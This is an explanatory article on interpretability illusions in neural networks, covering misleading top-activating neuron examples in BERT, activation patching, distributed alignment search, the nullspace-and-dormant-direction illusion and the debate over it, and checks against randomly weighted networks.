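# Interpretability illusions: when methods for reading neural networks mislead

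## What interpretability methods infer from a network's activations

An interpretability illusion is a finding that passes an interpretability method's own test but misdescribes how the neural network works. Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens in a network between input and output. They make claims such as "this unit detects negation" or "this layer holds the locations of landmarks", and each method has a test that a correct claim should pass.

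Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, used the term "interpretability illusion" for a problem in interpreting single units in BERT, a language model from Google. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, extended the term to a method that overwrites part of a network's internal state and checks whether the answer changes. Adebayo and colleagues had raised a similar concern in 2018, when they found that a popular method for highlighting the pixels behind an image classifier's decision gave much the same results whether or not the classifier had been trained.

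### Directions in a space of activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a part of the network computes while processing an input. A neuron is one entry in that list. If a part of the network computes 768 numbers, its activation is a point in a space with 768 axes, one per neuron.

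Researchers can also look along directions other than the axes. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, written as a vector v of length one. The dot product v·act, which is the sum of each neuron's value times its weight, measures how far an activation extends along v. A single neuron is the direction with one weight equal to 1 and all the others equal to 0. A subspace is the set of activations that one or more directions span.

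Much of the field assumes that concepts lie along directions in a network's activations, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. Part of its appeal comes from word vectors of the early 2010s. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as if one direction stood for gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples. Some language models represent the days of the week in a circle, and the numbers in an addition problem along a spiral. The weak version is hard to refute because failing to find a direction for one concept in one model is little evidence about other concepts and other models.

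Results also depend on which concept researchers look for. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished white stones from black with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers used "my stone" and "your stone" as the categories instead. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right. The methods below still rely on it heavily.

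### The residual stream and the MLP layer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token position to another, and MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron"), which transform the information at each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the now standard picture of how these layers communicate. At each token position the network keeps a running sum, the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token, and every layer adds its output:

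stream = embedding + sum of the outputs of all layers so far

Interpretability researchers say that a layer "reads from" the residual stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix, and "writes to" it when it adds a vector. The stream's individual coordinates therefore have no special status. If we rotated the whole space and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the network would behave identically. So a concept may lie along any direction in the stream.

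An MLP layer expands the residual stream into a larger number of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and multiplies the result by an output matrix, W_out, to return it to the width of the stream. Because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, individual neurons are more likely to be meaningful than individual axes of the stream.

In GPT-2 Small, a much-studied OpenAI model, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, and its output matrix, W_out, maps their activations to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. Because the output has far fewer dimensions than the input, many changes in the activations have no effect on it. The directions of these changes make up the matrix's nullspace. The directions perpendicular to the nullspace make up the rowspace, and only the part of a change that lies in the rowspace affects the output. For example, suppose a layer has three neurons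 and W_out produces two numbers: the sum of neurons 1 and 2, and the value of neuron 3. Raising neuron 1 by one and lowering neuron 2 by one changes neither output, so (1, −1, 0) lies in the nullspace. The rowspace consists of the combinations of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

According to Makelov and colleagues, the nullspace of W_out in GPT-2 Small has at least 2,304 dimensions, which is at least three quarters of the space of MLP activations. The neurons influence the rest of the network only through W_out, so a change within the nullspace does not affect the model's output. Any direction v in the space of MLP activations is the sum of two perpendicular parts, one in the nullspace and one in the rowspace.

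### Reading activations and changing them

To find out what a neuron represents, a researcher can run the network on a large collection of sentences, sort them by the neuron's activation, and read the top ten. If all ten mention rivers, the researcher would naturally guess that the neuron detects rivers. The same method, which Bolukbasi and colleagues tested, can be applied to any direction in activation space by sorting the sentences by the dot product of their activations with that direction. A related but more systematic method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations.

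This kind of inference is correlational. It establishes that the activation goes along with the concept on the text the researcher used, but other text might suggest another concept. The rest of the network also might not use the activation. For example, a direction in the nullspace of W_out could track rivers perfectly without affecting the output.

Causal methods deal with that second worry by changing an activation and watching the output. The most common one is activation patching, or the interchange intervention. Makelov and colleagues explain it with two prompts. Prompt A is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris". Prompt B is "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The experiment takes three runs:

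1. Run the model on A and store the activation of one component, such as the output of one MLP layer at the last token.
2. Run the model on B without interference, for comparison.
3. Run the model on B again, but overwrite that component's activation with the value from A. Everything downstream then computes as usual.

If the third run gives "Paris", the component matters for recalling where the landmark is. This inference requires closely matched prompts. Both prompts here are English sentences about a landmark's location, so the patch changes little besides the landmark. Patching into "The capital of Italy is" would mix a change of landmark with a change of question.

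Often the answer moves only part of the way. Researchers then measure the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" and express the shift as a fraction of the full gap between the two prompts:

score = (patched run − run on B) / (run on A − run on B)

A score near 0 means the patch had little effect, and a score near 1 means it recovered most of A's behavior. Scores below 0 or above 1 also occur.

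Some networks have backup components, inactive on normal inputs, that compensate when an earlier component changes, so a component can matter even though patching it appears to have no effect. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, therefore concludes too much when it takes an unchanged answer to mean that the relevant information is elsewhere in the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, cautions that a failed patch does not prove a variable irrelevant and that a successful one does not prove it the unique cause.

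### Patching a single direction

A whole component carries many pieces of information at once. To isolate one of them, a researcher can patch a subspace and leave the rest of the activation alone. For a single direction v of length one, patching from A into B gives

act_patched = act_B + (v·act_A − v·act_B) v

The first term, act_B, is the model's unmodified activation on B. The bracket is a single number, the difference along v between the activations on the two prompts. Multiplying it by v gives the step that changes the activation's value along v to the one it had on A. The activation keeps its value from B in every direction perpendicular to v. For a subspace of several dimensions, there is one such step for each of a set of perpendicular directions that span the subspace.

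Suppose a component has two neurons, v = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (10, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 2) on prompt B. The dot products with v are 6 and 1, a difference of 5, so patching along v adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to B's activation. The result is (2, 6), whose dot product with v is 6, as on A. But the second neuron is now 6, although it was 0 on A and 2 on B. Copying one direction can therefore create an activation that neither prompt produces and that may lie outside anything the network computes on normal text. Patching the whole component avoids this at the component itself, because it inserts an activation the network computed on A.

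The formula also shows when a patch cannot change the output. If the two prompts have the same value along v, the bracket is zero and the activation stays the same. If v lies in a subspace that the rest of the network ignores, the activation changes but the output does not.

### Learning the direction: distributed alignment search

There are infinitely many directions to try. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) proposed distributed alignment search (DAS), which searches for good directions by gradient descent, the same procedure of small corrective steps used to train networks. Earlier methods searched by brute force through groups of neurons, assuming that each concept has neurons to itself. DAS drops this assumption because a network may spread one concept over many neurons, and one neuron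 may take part in several concepts.

Their illustration is a tiny network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes both. The output is the sum of the two neurons minus 1.8, and a positive result means "true". On the input (0, 1), the neurons are −0.34 and 0.94 and the output is −1.2, so the network correctly answers "false". If the first neuron represented the first input, patching in its value from a run on (1, 1) would turn that input into a 1 and the answer into "true". But the patch changes the neuron to 0.60 and the output to −0.26, so the answer stays "false". The network does represent its first input separately, but along a direction at an angle to the neurons. Undoing the rotation and patching along that direction changes the output to 0.08, which means "true". A researcher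 who looked only at neurons would conclude that the network has no separate representation of its first input.

DAS automates the search for that angle. The researcher writes a hypothesis as a small program with named intermediate variables, for example "which city the landmark is in". For many pairs of inputs, the program computes what the answer for one input should be if that variable took its value from the other. DAS starts from an arbitrary direction or subspace, patches along it, measures how far the network's output is from the program's answer, and adjusts the direction to shrink the gap. Training changes only the direction, not the network's weights.

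The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patches after which the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the standard practice of computing IIA on new pairs, so that a direction cannot score well just by fitting the pairs used in the search. IIA counts only whether the answer matches the prediction, so a patch that moves the logits halfway toward the predicted answer can still count as a failure.

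DAS found structure that the older methods missed. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether the objects match within both of two pairs or within neither. They hypothesized that the network checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. The best alignment that a brute-force search found with groups of neurons had an IIA of 60%, where guessing gives 50%, while DAS reached 100%.

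They also ran DAS on networks with random, untrained weights, which perform this task at chance. The search did not raise IIA in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. The authors took the experiment as a check that DAS cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure. The result in the large networks is less reassuring, because those networks had learned no equality relation for a direction to represent. With enough dimensions, a search that rewards the right answer can find ways of producing it that the network did not learn in training.

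A high IIA means that patching a certain subspace makes the network answer as the hypothesis predicts. Researchers usually want to conclude more than this. They want to know that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes the mechanism the network uses on normal inputs, without patching. They therefore need to know when passing such a test reveals that mechanism, rather than only a way to change the output. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask whether the effect of a learned patch belongs to the network or to the objective used to train the patch.

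## Observation: neurons that seem to encode one concept

In the simplest interpretability illusion, which does not involve patching, the sentences that most strongly activate a neuron suggest the wrong concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed how easily this happens in BERT by reading the same neurons' top sentences from several collections of text.

### One neuron, several apparent meanings

BERT puts a special marker token at the front of every input, and researchers often treat the activation at that marker as a summary of the whole sentence. The study looked at single entries of this activation, called neurons, after layer 12, the model's last. The sentences came from four corpora: Quora questions, a question-answering benchmark, Wikipedia, and a collection of books. For each neuron, annotators read the sentences that activated it most, one corpus at a time, and noted any pattern they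 saw.

A neuron often seemed to have a clear, simple meaning in one corpus and a different, equally clear meaning in another. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, whereas a neuron with one stable meaning would have had one. They also looked briefly at layers 2 and 7 and found similar results.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion partly to the corpora, each of which covers a narrow range of possible English sentences. Quora has few descriptions of battles, and Wikipedia has few requests for advice. If a neuron responds to both kinds of text, a researcher who uses only one of these corpora will see only part of its behavior.

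BERT's embedding space also contributes, because sentences with similar meanings lie close together in it. The sentences at the far end of any direction are therefore likely to be neighbors and to share a topic. In an invented example, an encyclopedia has clusters of sentences about songs, battles and rivers, with average scores of 3.1, 1.2 and 0.4 along some direction, so nearly all of its top ten sentences are about songs. A collection of questions has clusters about exams and cooking, with average scores of 2.8 and 0.9 along the same direction, so its top ten are about exams. The direction has no special connection with songs or exams, which just happen to be the clusters furthest along it.

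The illusion depends on this clustering. Suppose the sentences instead formed a round Gaussian cloud in 768 dimensions. The top ten out of a million would score between four and five standard deviations above average along the chosen direction, but in the other 767 directions they would differ as much as any ten sentences picked at random. A reader would probably find nothing in common among them. BERT, however, has learned to group sentences by meaning, so a pattern among the top sentences is real evidence about the embedding space but only weak evidence about the neuron.

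Annotator error is a third cause. People are good at finding themes, and they sometimes find one in ten sentences that share nothing relevant.

Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same effect for linear combinations of neurons, including random ones, so studying directions instead of single neurons does not avoid the problem. They classify directions by how widely each one tracks its concept. A global concept direction tracks it in all kinds of text, a dataset-level direction only within one corpus, and a local direction only within a small region of the embedding space. Top-activating sentences from one corpus cannot distinguish these cases, so Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing every hypothesis on several datasets. They also found tentative evidence that some global directions exist.

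### The contrast with "knowledge neurons"

Work from the same year seemed to support the opposite conclusion. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai et al., 2021) reported that BERT has neurons that store particular facts, such as that Baku is the capital of Azerbaijan. Raising or lowering these neurons' activations made the right answer more or less likely.

The two results are compatible. Dai and colleagues looked for neurons tied to a fact, and those may be more specialized than the average neuron. Their prompts also isolated one relation at a time, whereas ordinary sentences mix many. Finally, the word "neuron" refers to different things in the two studies. The knowledge neurons are hidden units of BERT's MLP layers, while those in the illusion study are coordinates of a whole layer's output. These coordinates are less likely to be meaningful individually, so it is not surprising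 that they behaved like random directions.

The causal test also doesn't show that a neuron encodes only one concept. If changing a neuron makes "Baku" less likely, the neuron contributes to that answer, but it may contribute to many unrelated answers too.

### Scoring a description

A common way to check a description of a neuron is still to show people the inputs that activate it most and ask whether the description fits. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) explain in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that this check can miss descriptions that are too broad. Their example has six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that activates only on the first three. The right description is "pet", but "animal" gets the same perfect score because it also fits those three pictures. Checking the other three would reveal the error, since they show animals but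 don't activate the neuron.

A better score is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the description, divided by the number that do at least one of these. "Pet" then scores 3/3, "animal" 3/6 and "dog" 2/3.

This led to two sanity checks for scoring methods, both of which start from a correct description and the list of inputs it applies to. The missing labels test removes a random half of the inputs from the list, which makes the description too specific. The extra labels test doubles the list with random inputs, which makes the description too general. A usable score should fall in both tests. Of the 18 scores compared, five passed, including the ordinary correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept. A score based only on the top-activating inputs did not fall for any neuron in the extra labels test.

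A popular compromise, taking half the sample from the top activations and half at random, doesn't fully solve this. Correlation fell for only 60% of neurons in the extra labels test with this sampling, compared with more than 99% when all the inputs were sampled evenly. The concept is usually rare, so a few random inputs seldom include the cases that would show a description is too broad.

These checks would catch many bad descriptions, but a description could pass them and still be the kind of illusion reported in 2021, because every score is computed on a particular dataset. A description can match a neuron's activations across their full range on Wikipedia text and fail on text from Quora. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend scoring a description on different data from the data used to write it, but this helps only if the new data are also a different kind of text.

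### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A more drastic check is to run a method on a network with random weights. Such a network has no learned mechanism to find, so any explanation the method produces is a false positive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that predicted the emotions those people showed. They had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

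The paper's demonstration uses a BERT with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level, but a standard correction for multiple tests should remove those correlations. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, which is harder to dismiss. It probably succeeded because a random network still gives different activations to different words, and the words of a review carry its sentiment. The probe can therefore predict sentiment even if the network has computed nothing about it.

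Other methods have the same weakness. Adebayo and colleagues found it in 2018 in saliency maps, the pixel-highlighting method for image classifiers. A newer case is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers adopted it because single neurons seemed to mix concepts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that sparse autoencoders extract seemingly interpretable features from transformers with random weights. This may be because text already consists of many sparse, overlapping concepts, which a random network mostly preserves. Some features of trained models clearly do come from learned computation, but the usual averaged scores often fail to show which ones.

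The proposed statistical remedy is to treat an explanation as an estimate, report its uncertainty, and compare it with what the same method finds in a randomized network. If a probe does better on the trained network than on each of 20 randomized copies, the probability of that result under the null hypothesis is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. For probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. Comparisons that need less compute include shuffling the labels or rotating the activations at random, neither of which requires a new network.

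A comparison with random weights might well have missed the illusion in BERT, because the trained model really does group sentences by meaning. Random rotation suits the problem better because it tests whether a neuron looks more meaningful than a random direction in the same network, and Bolukbasi and colleagues had found clear patterns for random directions too. But even a neuron that looks more meaningful than random directions on one corpus may appear to encode a different concept on the next.

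### The 2026 case for neurons

By 2023 most of the field had abandoned neurons as the unit of explanation. Anthropic (2023) described many neurons as polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example was a neuron in an image classifier that fired on both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that the older view, that neurons mix unrelated concepts, was largely a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish that view. The essay counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that roughly 90% of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The essay attributes much of the apparent mixing to neurons expanding what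 they detect during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the top examples from the finished network could easily call these unrelated.

The 90% figure is rough, as Cammarata acknowledges. It depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one concept. A neuron for the Titanic also fires weakly on stories about other voyages and on steam engines, which could count as one concept or several.

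A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested descriptions more formally. It grouped each neuron's firings by the circuits involved, meaning the earlier neurons that drive it and the later ones that use its output. Most neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had only one group, or one that accounted for nearly all of the effect. AI agents then wrote descriptions, and a judge model using them was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activate a neuron from random text. A model also used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

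Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, cite the BERT study as one of the reasons researchers moved away from neurons. They respond by examining what a neuron writes to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. An MLP neuron writes one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and one about the fourth Gospel's author (John the Evangelist). An automated description based on the neuron's activating inputs did not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

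### Whether the newer methods escape the 2021 problem

Looking at a neuron's outputs avoids part of this problem, because the vector it writes is in the model's weights and stays the same whatever corpus the researcher picks. But when the neuron fires still depends on the text, and so does the 1% figure, which is a share of sampled cases. In practice, researchers also combine evidence from outputs with evidence from activating text. For the safety applications in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same authors chose neurons partly from their top-activating passages.

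Goodfire's two tests are much stronger than reading ten sentences, but each has a gap. One checks whether a description can tell activating passages from random text. This resembles the half-top, half-random sampling that lets overly general descriptions pass. The other uses new text written from the description, so it isn't limited to the original corpus, which is an improvement on the 2021 work. It can confirm that the described inputs activate the neuron, but not that other inputs leave it inactive, so it favors overly specific descriptions. The tests partly make up for each other's gaps, but neither replaces a comparison across different kinds of text.

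testingthewaters (2026) raised that objection in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asking which documents Goodfire used and whether the descriptions would hold on gibberish, jailbreak prompts, or patterns that a model must learn within the prompt. Safety researchers would most want an explanation to hold on those inputs.

The choice of text may matter even within a single model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that neurons in these blocks look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering algorithm sorted the tokens in place of the router. Much of the apparent selectivity in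 those models came from the narrow range of text each neuron received, as it had with the BERT corpora. inneratom-ai had not run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on which token is involved.

They also measured how many neurons a model needs on each token to keep its prediction loss within 2.9% of normal. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, so a full explanation of a single prediction could be very long even if every neuron had one clear function. As of late November 2026, their direct test of Cammarata's 90% estimate was still to come.

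## Theory: how a patch can succeed through an unused pathway

A patch along one direction can change a model's answer only if the prompts differ along that direction and the rest of the network responds to it. A direction that carries a concept the network uses has both properties. Makelov and colleagues showed that a direction can also have both by combining two components, one that differs between the prompts and one that the rest of the network responds to, even if neither plays any part in the network's normal computation.

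### Combining a disconnected and a dormant direction

One source is a causally disconnected direction, such as one in the nullspace of an MLP layer's output matrix. Activations along it may differ between prompts, but those differences don't affect the network's output. The other source is a dormant direction, along which activations hardly vary on normal inputs but would change the output if they did. Patching along either direction alone doesn't change the output.

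Now let n be a disconnected direction and r a dormant one, perpendicular and each of length one, and patch from prompt A into prompt B along v = (n + r)/√2. Write D for the difference between the prompts along n. The difference along v is D/√2, since r contributes nothing to it, so the patch adds

(D/√2) v = (D/2) n + (D/2) r

The first term has no effect on the output. The second changes the output by moving the activation D/2 along the dormant direction, which neither prompt does by itself. In an MLP layer, this adds (D/2) W_out r to the residual stream.

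If v makes an angle α with n, the step along r is D cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees. A search that rewards a large effect should therefore favor equal weights on n and r. Subspaces with more dimensions have the same problem, because adding directions that barely vary between the prompts leaves the patch almost unchanged.

### A network with three neurons

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a small network. It takes a number x, computes three hidden values h = (x, 0, x), and outputs y = 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first neuron copies x but is disconnected, meaning the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant, meaning it is always 0, but changing it would change the output by twice as much. The third carries x to the output.

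Suppose the original input is x = 1 and the patch comes from x′ = 5, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0) to the original hidden values, which gives h = (3, 2, 1) and y = 2×2 + 1 = 5.

The two patches produce the same output for every pair of inputs, so any score based on the output will be the same for both. But in the second case, the third neuron keeps its old value of 1, and the new answer comes through the second neuron, which is 0 on every normal input.

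### Why MLP layers should contain such directions

Suppose an early attention head writes a yes-or-no feature to the residual stream along a direction u, and a later head reads it there. An MLP layer between them has no role in the task. The feature can reach the later head without going through this layer because the stream is a running sum. Makelov and colleagues argue that the layer's activations should still contain a disconnected direction and a dormant direction that together seem to carry the feature.

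The dormant direction comes from the output matrix. In GPT-2 Small this matrix has full rank, so for any vector in the stream, including u, some pattern of neuron activations produces it. If the layer normally contributes nothing to the task, its activations should vary little along the pattern that produces u.

The disconnected direction is harder to establish. The layer's input is the whole stream, including the feature, so its activations will probably differ with the feature. But the difference must also remain after the nonlinearity and appear in the nullspace. To check, they took 250,000 sets of four activations per layer from ordinary web text. For each set they computed the dot product of two differences between activations, first before the nonlinearity, then after it with only the nullspace part kept. The two dot products were close to proportional in every layer but the first,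 with an r² of about 0.8 or more. They also proved that if the proportionality were exact, any two groups that a flat boundary separates before the nonlinearity would remain separable in the nullspace.

In another test, they nudged the stream forward or backward along a random direction and trained a classifier to tell from the MLP activations which way it had moved. The classifier was right 83% of the time when the nudge was a thousandth of the stream's length, and 99.6% of the time when it was a tenth. This evidence is less direct because the classifier could use all of the activations, not just the nullspace part.

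The argument depends very little on what the MLP layer has learned. The layer only needs to sit between two communicating components, and Makelov and colleagues found a working direction even after replacing the MLP weights with random ones. A successful patch inside an MLP layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer takes part in the task. However, the argument doesn't establish how large the effect will be, and the direction might change the output only slightly.

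They consider the residual stream safer to patch because it is a bottleneck. The stream at a token position contains everything the network has computed so far at that position, so no earlier component there can send the feature around the patch. An MLP layer is not a bottleneck, because the feature can bypass it through the stream. In the toy network, the third neuron corresponds to the stream and the other two to the MLP layer.

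### The nullspace test

Makelov and colleagues propose testing for the illusion by splitting the direction into its nullspace and rowspace parts and patching along the rowspace part alone. If the effect disappears, the original patch depended on a part of the activation that doesn't affect the network's output.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, applied this test to the third neuron of the toy network, the one that really carries the signal. The output depends on h only through the weights (0, 2, 1), so the rowspace is the line through that vector. The third neuron's direction splits as

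(0, 0, 1) = (0, −0.4, 0.8) + (0, 0.4, 0.2)

where the second vector is the rowspace part. The hidden values on the two inputs differ by (4, 0, 4), whose dot product with the rowspace part is 0.8. The patch then adds 0.8 × (0, 0.4, 0.2), which raises the output by 0.8, from 1 to 1.8. The full patch gave 5. By this test, the third neuron is an illusion too.

The arithmetic is correct, but it uses a vector that is too short. The patching formula assumes a direction of length one, and the effect shrinks with the squared length, which is 0.2 here. Makelov and colleagues describe their test as patching the subspace that the rowspace part spans, which amounts to rescaling that part to length one. The rescaled direction is (0, 2, 1)/√5. Patching along it adds (0, 1.6, 0.8), and the output is 2×1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the third neuron passes the test. According to a footnote in the reply, the original code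 does rescale, but this makes the apparent illusion larger, whereas in this example rescaling removes it.

That doesn't save the test here, because the supposedly illusory direction passes as well:

| Direction patched | Full patch | Rowspace part, not rescaled | Rowspace part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third neuron, (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Illusory, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Neither version singles out the illusory direction, and the version without rescaling penalizes the third neuron more. The toy network is too small for the test because it has only one output. Its rowspace is therefore a single line, and every direction with a nonzero rowspace component ends up on that line after rescaling.

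In GPT-2 Small the rowspace has 768 dimensions, and the rescaled test can do better. Suppose the activations on two prompts differ only along v, by an amount c. Patching along v adds c times v, but only c times the rowspace part of v reaches the rest of the network. Patching along the rescaled rowspace part adds that same amount, so v passes the test however much of it lies in the nullspace. If the rowspace part is dormant, the rescaled patch adds nothing and v fails. Wu and colleagues are right that a good direction can lie partly in the nullspace, but the rescaled test won't necessarily reject such a direction. Real activations differ in many ways at once, so failing the test is evidence of an illusion but not proof.

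### Whether the illusory direction is really illusory

In their reply, Wu and colleagues object mainly to the word "illusion". They agree that the pattern in MLP layers will be common, but call it "a simple fact about the geometry of representations". The activations that inputs can produce usually cover only part of the space, such as the line through (1, 0, 1) in the toy network, and that part need not be perpendicular to the nullspace. Wu and colleagues would regard any convincing examples found in real models as evidence of latent causal structure.

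They also point out that the toy network can be seen as computing x − x + x. Its output can be rewritten as

y = (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃

On normal inputs, each of the three terms contains a copy of x, and the first two cancel. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the first copy to 5 and leaves the other two at 1, so the output is 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. On this reading, the patch changed a real copy of the input whose effect another copy normally cancels.

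Makelov and colleagues had considered this reading and thought it less likely for MLP layers in real models. They doubted that many features would be strong individually yet cancel almost exactly, although researchers have found some attention heads that work against others. They also noted that most known mechanisms involve only a few components, so it would be surprising if every MLP layer between two communicating heads were involved, even if each contains a direction that works.

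A change of coordinates makes the problem sharper. Describe the same hidden values using three new perpendicular directions:

- d₁ = (1, 1, 0)/√2
- d₂ = (−1, 1, −2)/√6
- d₃ = (−1, 1, 1)/√3

On input x, the new coordinates d₁, d₂ and d₃ are about 0.71x, −1.22x and 0, and the output is about 1.41 d₁ + 1.73 d₃. Now d₁, the illusory direction, carries the signal. The output doesn't depend on d₂, so d₂ is disconnected, and d₃ is dormant. The old third neuron equals about −0.82 d₂ + 0.58 d₃, a mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction. The illusory direction and the old third neuron have swapped roles, though the network still computes the same function.

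Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the toy example. They argue that in a transformer, the same rotation would have to mix an MLP layer's neurons with the residual stream, which are different components. Most of the manipulation of text in the prompt seems to happen in attention heads, while MLP layers seem more involved in recalling facts and common word pairs. An explanation that blended them would probably be more complicated. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on prior evidence about which parts of a transformer are natural units, because the algebra that explains the patch's effect can't determine which set of coordinates is right.

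### Nonlinear maps can align almost anything

DAS at least restricts its search to linear subspaces. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens without that restriction. They allow any invertible map from a layer's activations to a new set of variables. The researcher swaps some of those variables between inputs and maps the result back. Their theorem states that, for any algorithm that solves a task and any network that solves it too, some such map makes the network respond to swaps exactly as the algorithm predicts. It needs five assumptions:

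1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. No layer gives two different inputs the same activation.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets the map identify each input, and the third guarantees that there is always an activation that produces the required answer. The map can then work like an enormous lookup table. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem doesn't imply that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

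In practice, training could find some of these maps. The experiments used Pythia language models on a task where a sentence introduces two people, one gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. With a flexible nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was close to 100% even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task and so fall outside the theorem. But IIA was low when the test sentences used names absent from training. With linear maps, IIA rose roughly as the model learned the task.

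The theorem shows that a perfect score means little without limits on the search, and that the choice of limits depends on an assumption about how networks encode information. It does not count against DAS as people normally use it. The linear case has a separate problem involving the size of the effect.

### When a part moves the output more than the whole

Patching along a learned direction often changes a model's output more than copying the entire activation does, even though the entire activation includes the component along that direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain this with a first-order calculation, which ignores curvature. Let Δ be the difference between the activations on the two inputs, and let w be the gradient of the output, meaning how fast the output changes as the activation moves along each axis. Copying the whole activation changes the output by w·Δ, while patching along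 a direction d changes it by (w·d)(d·Δ). Over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to w·Δ. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than copying the whole activation only if the combined effect of the other directions is in the opposite direction.

Their two-dimensional example has Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Copying the whole activation has an effect of 1. Copying only the component along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.207, and copying only the perpendicular component has an effect of −0.207. The input changes only the first coordinate, so the direction that isolates that change is (1, 0), and copying along it has an effect of 1. The halfway direction's larger effect therefore doesn't mean that it represents the concept better.

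Changing the gradient to w = (0, 1) produces the illusion from 2023. The first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant. Copying the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction has an effect of 1/2, and patching along the direction perpendicular to it has an effect of −1/2.

But patching an illusory direction doesn't always have a larger effect than patching all the hidden values. In the three-neuron network, both change the output from 1 to 5, so comparing the sizes of their effects would not reveal the illusion. The same formula also shows that patching the direction halfway between Δ = (4, 0, 4) and w = (0, 2, 1) raises the output to about 9.3, which is more than either of the two disputed directions does.

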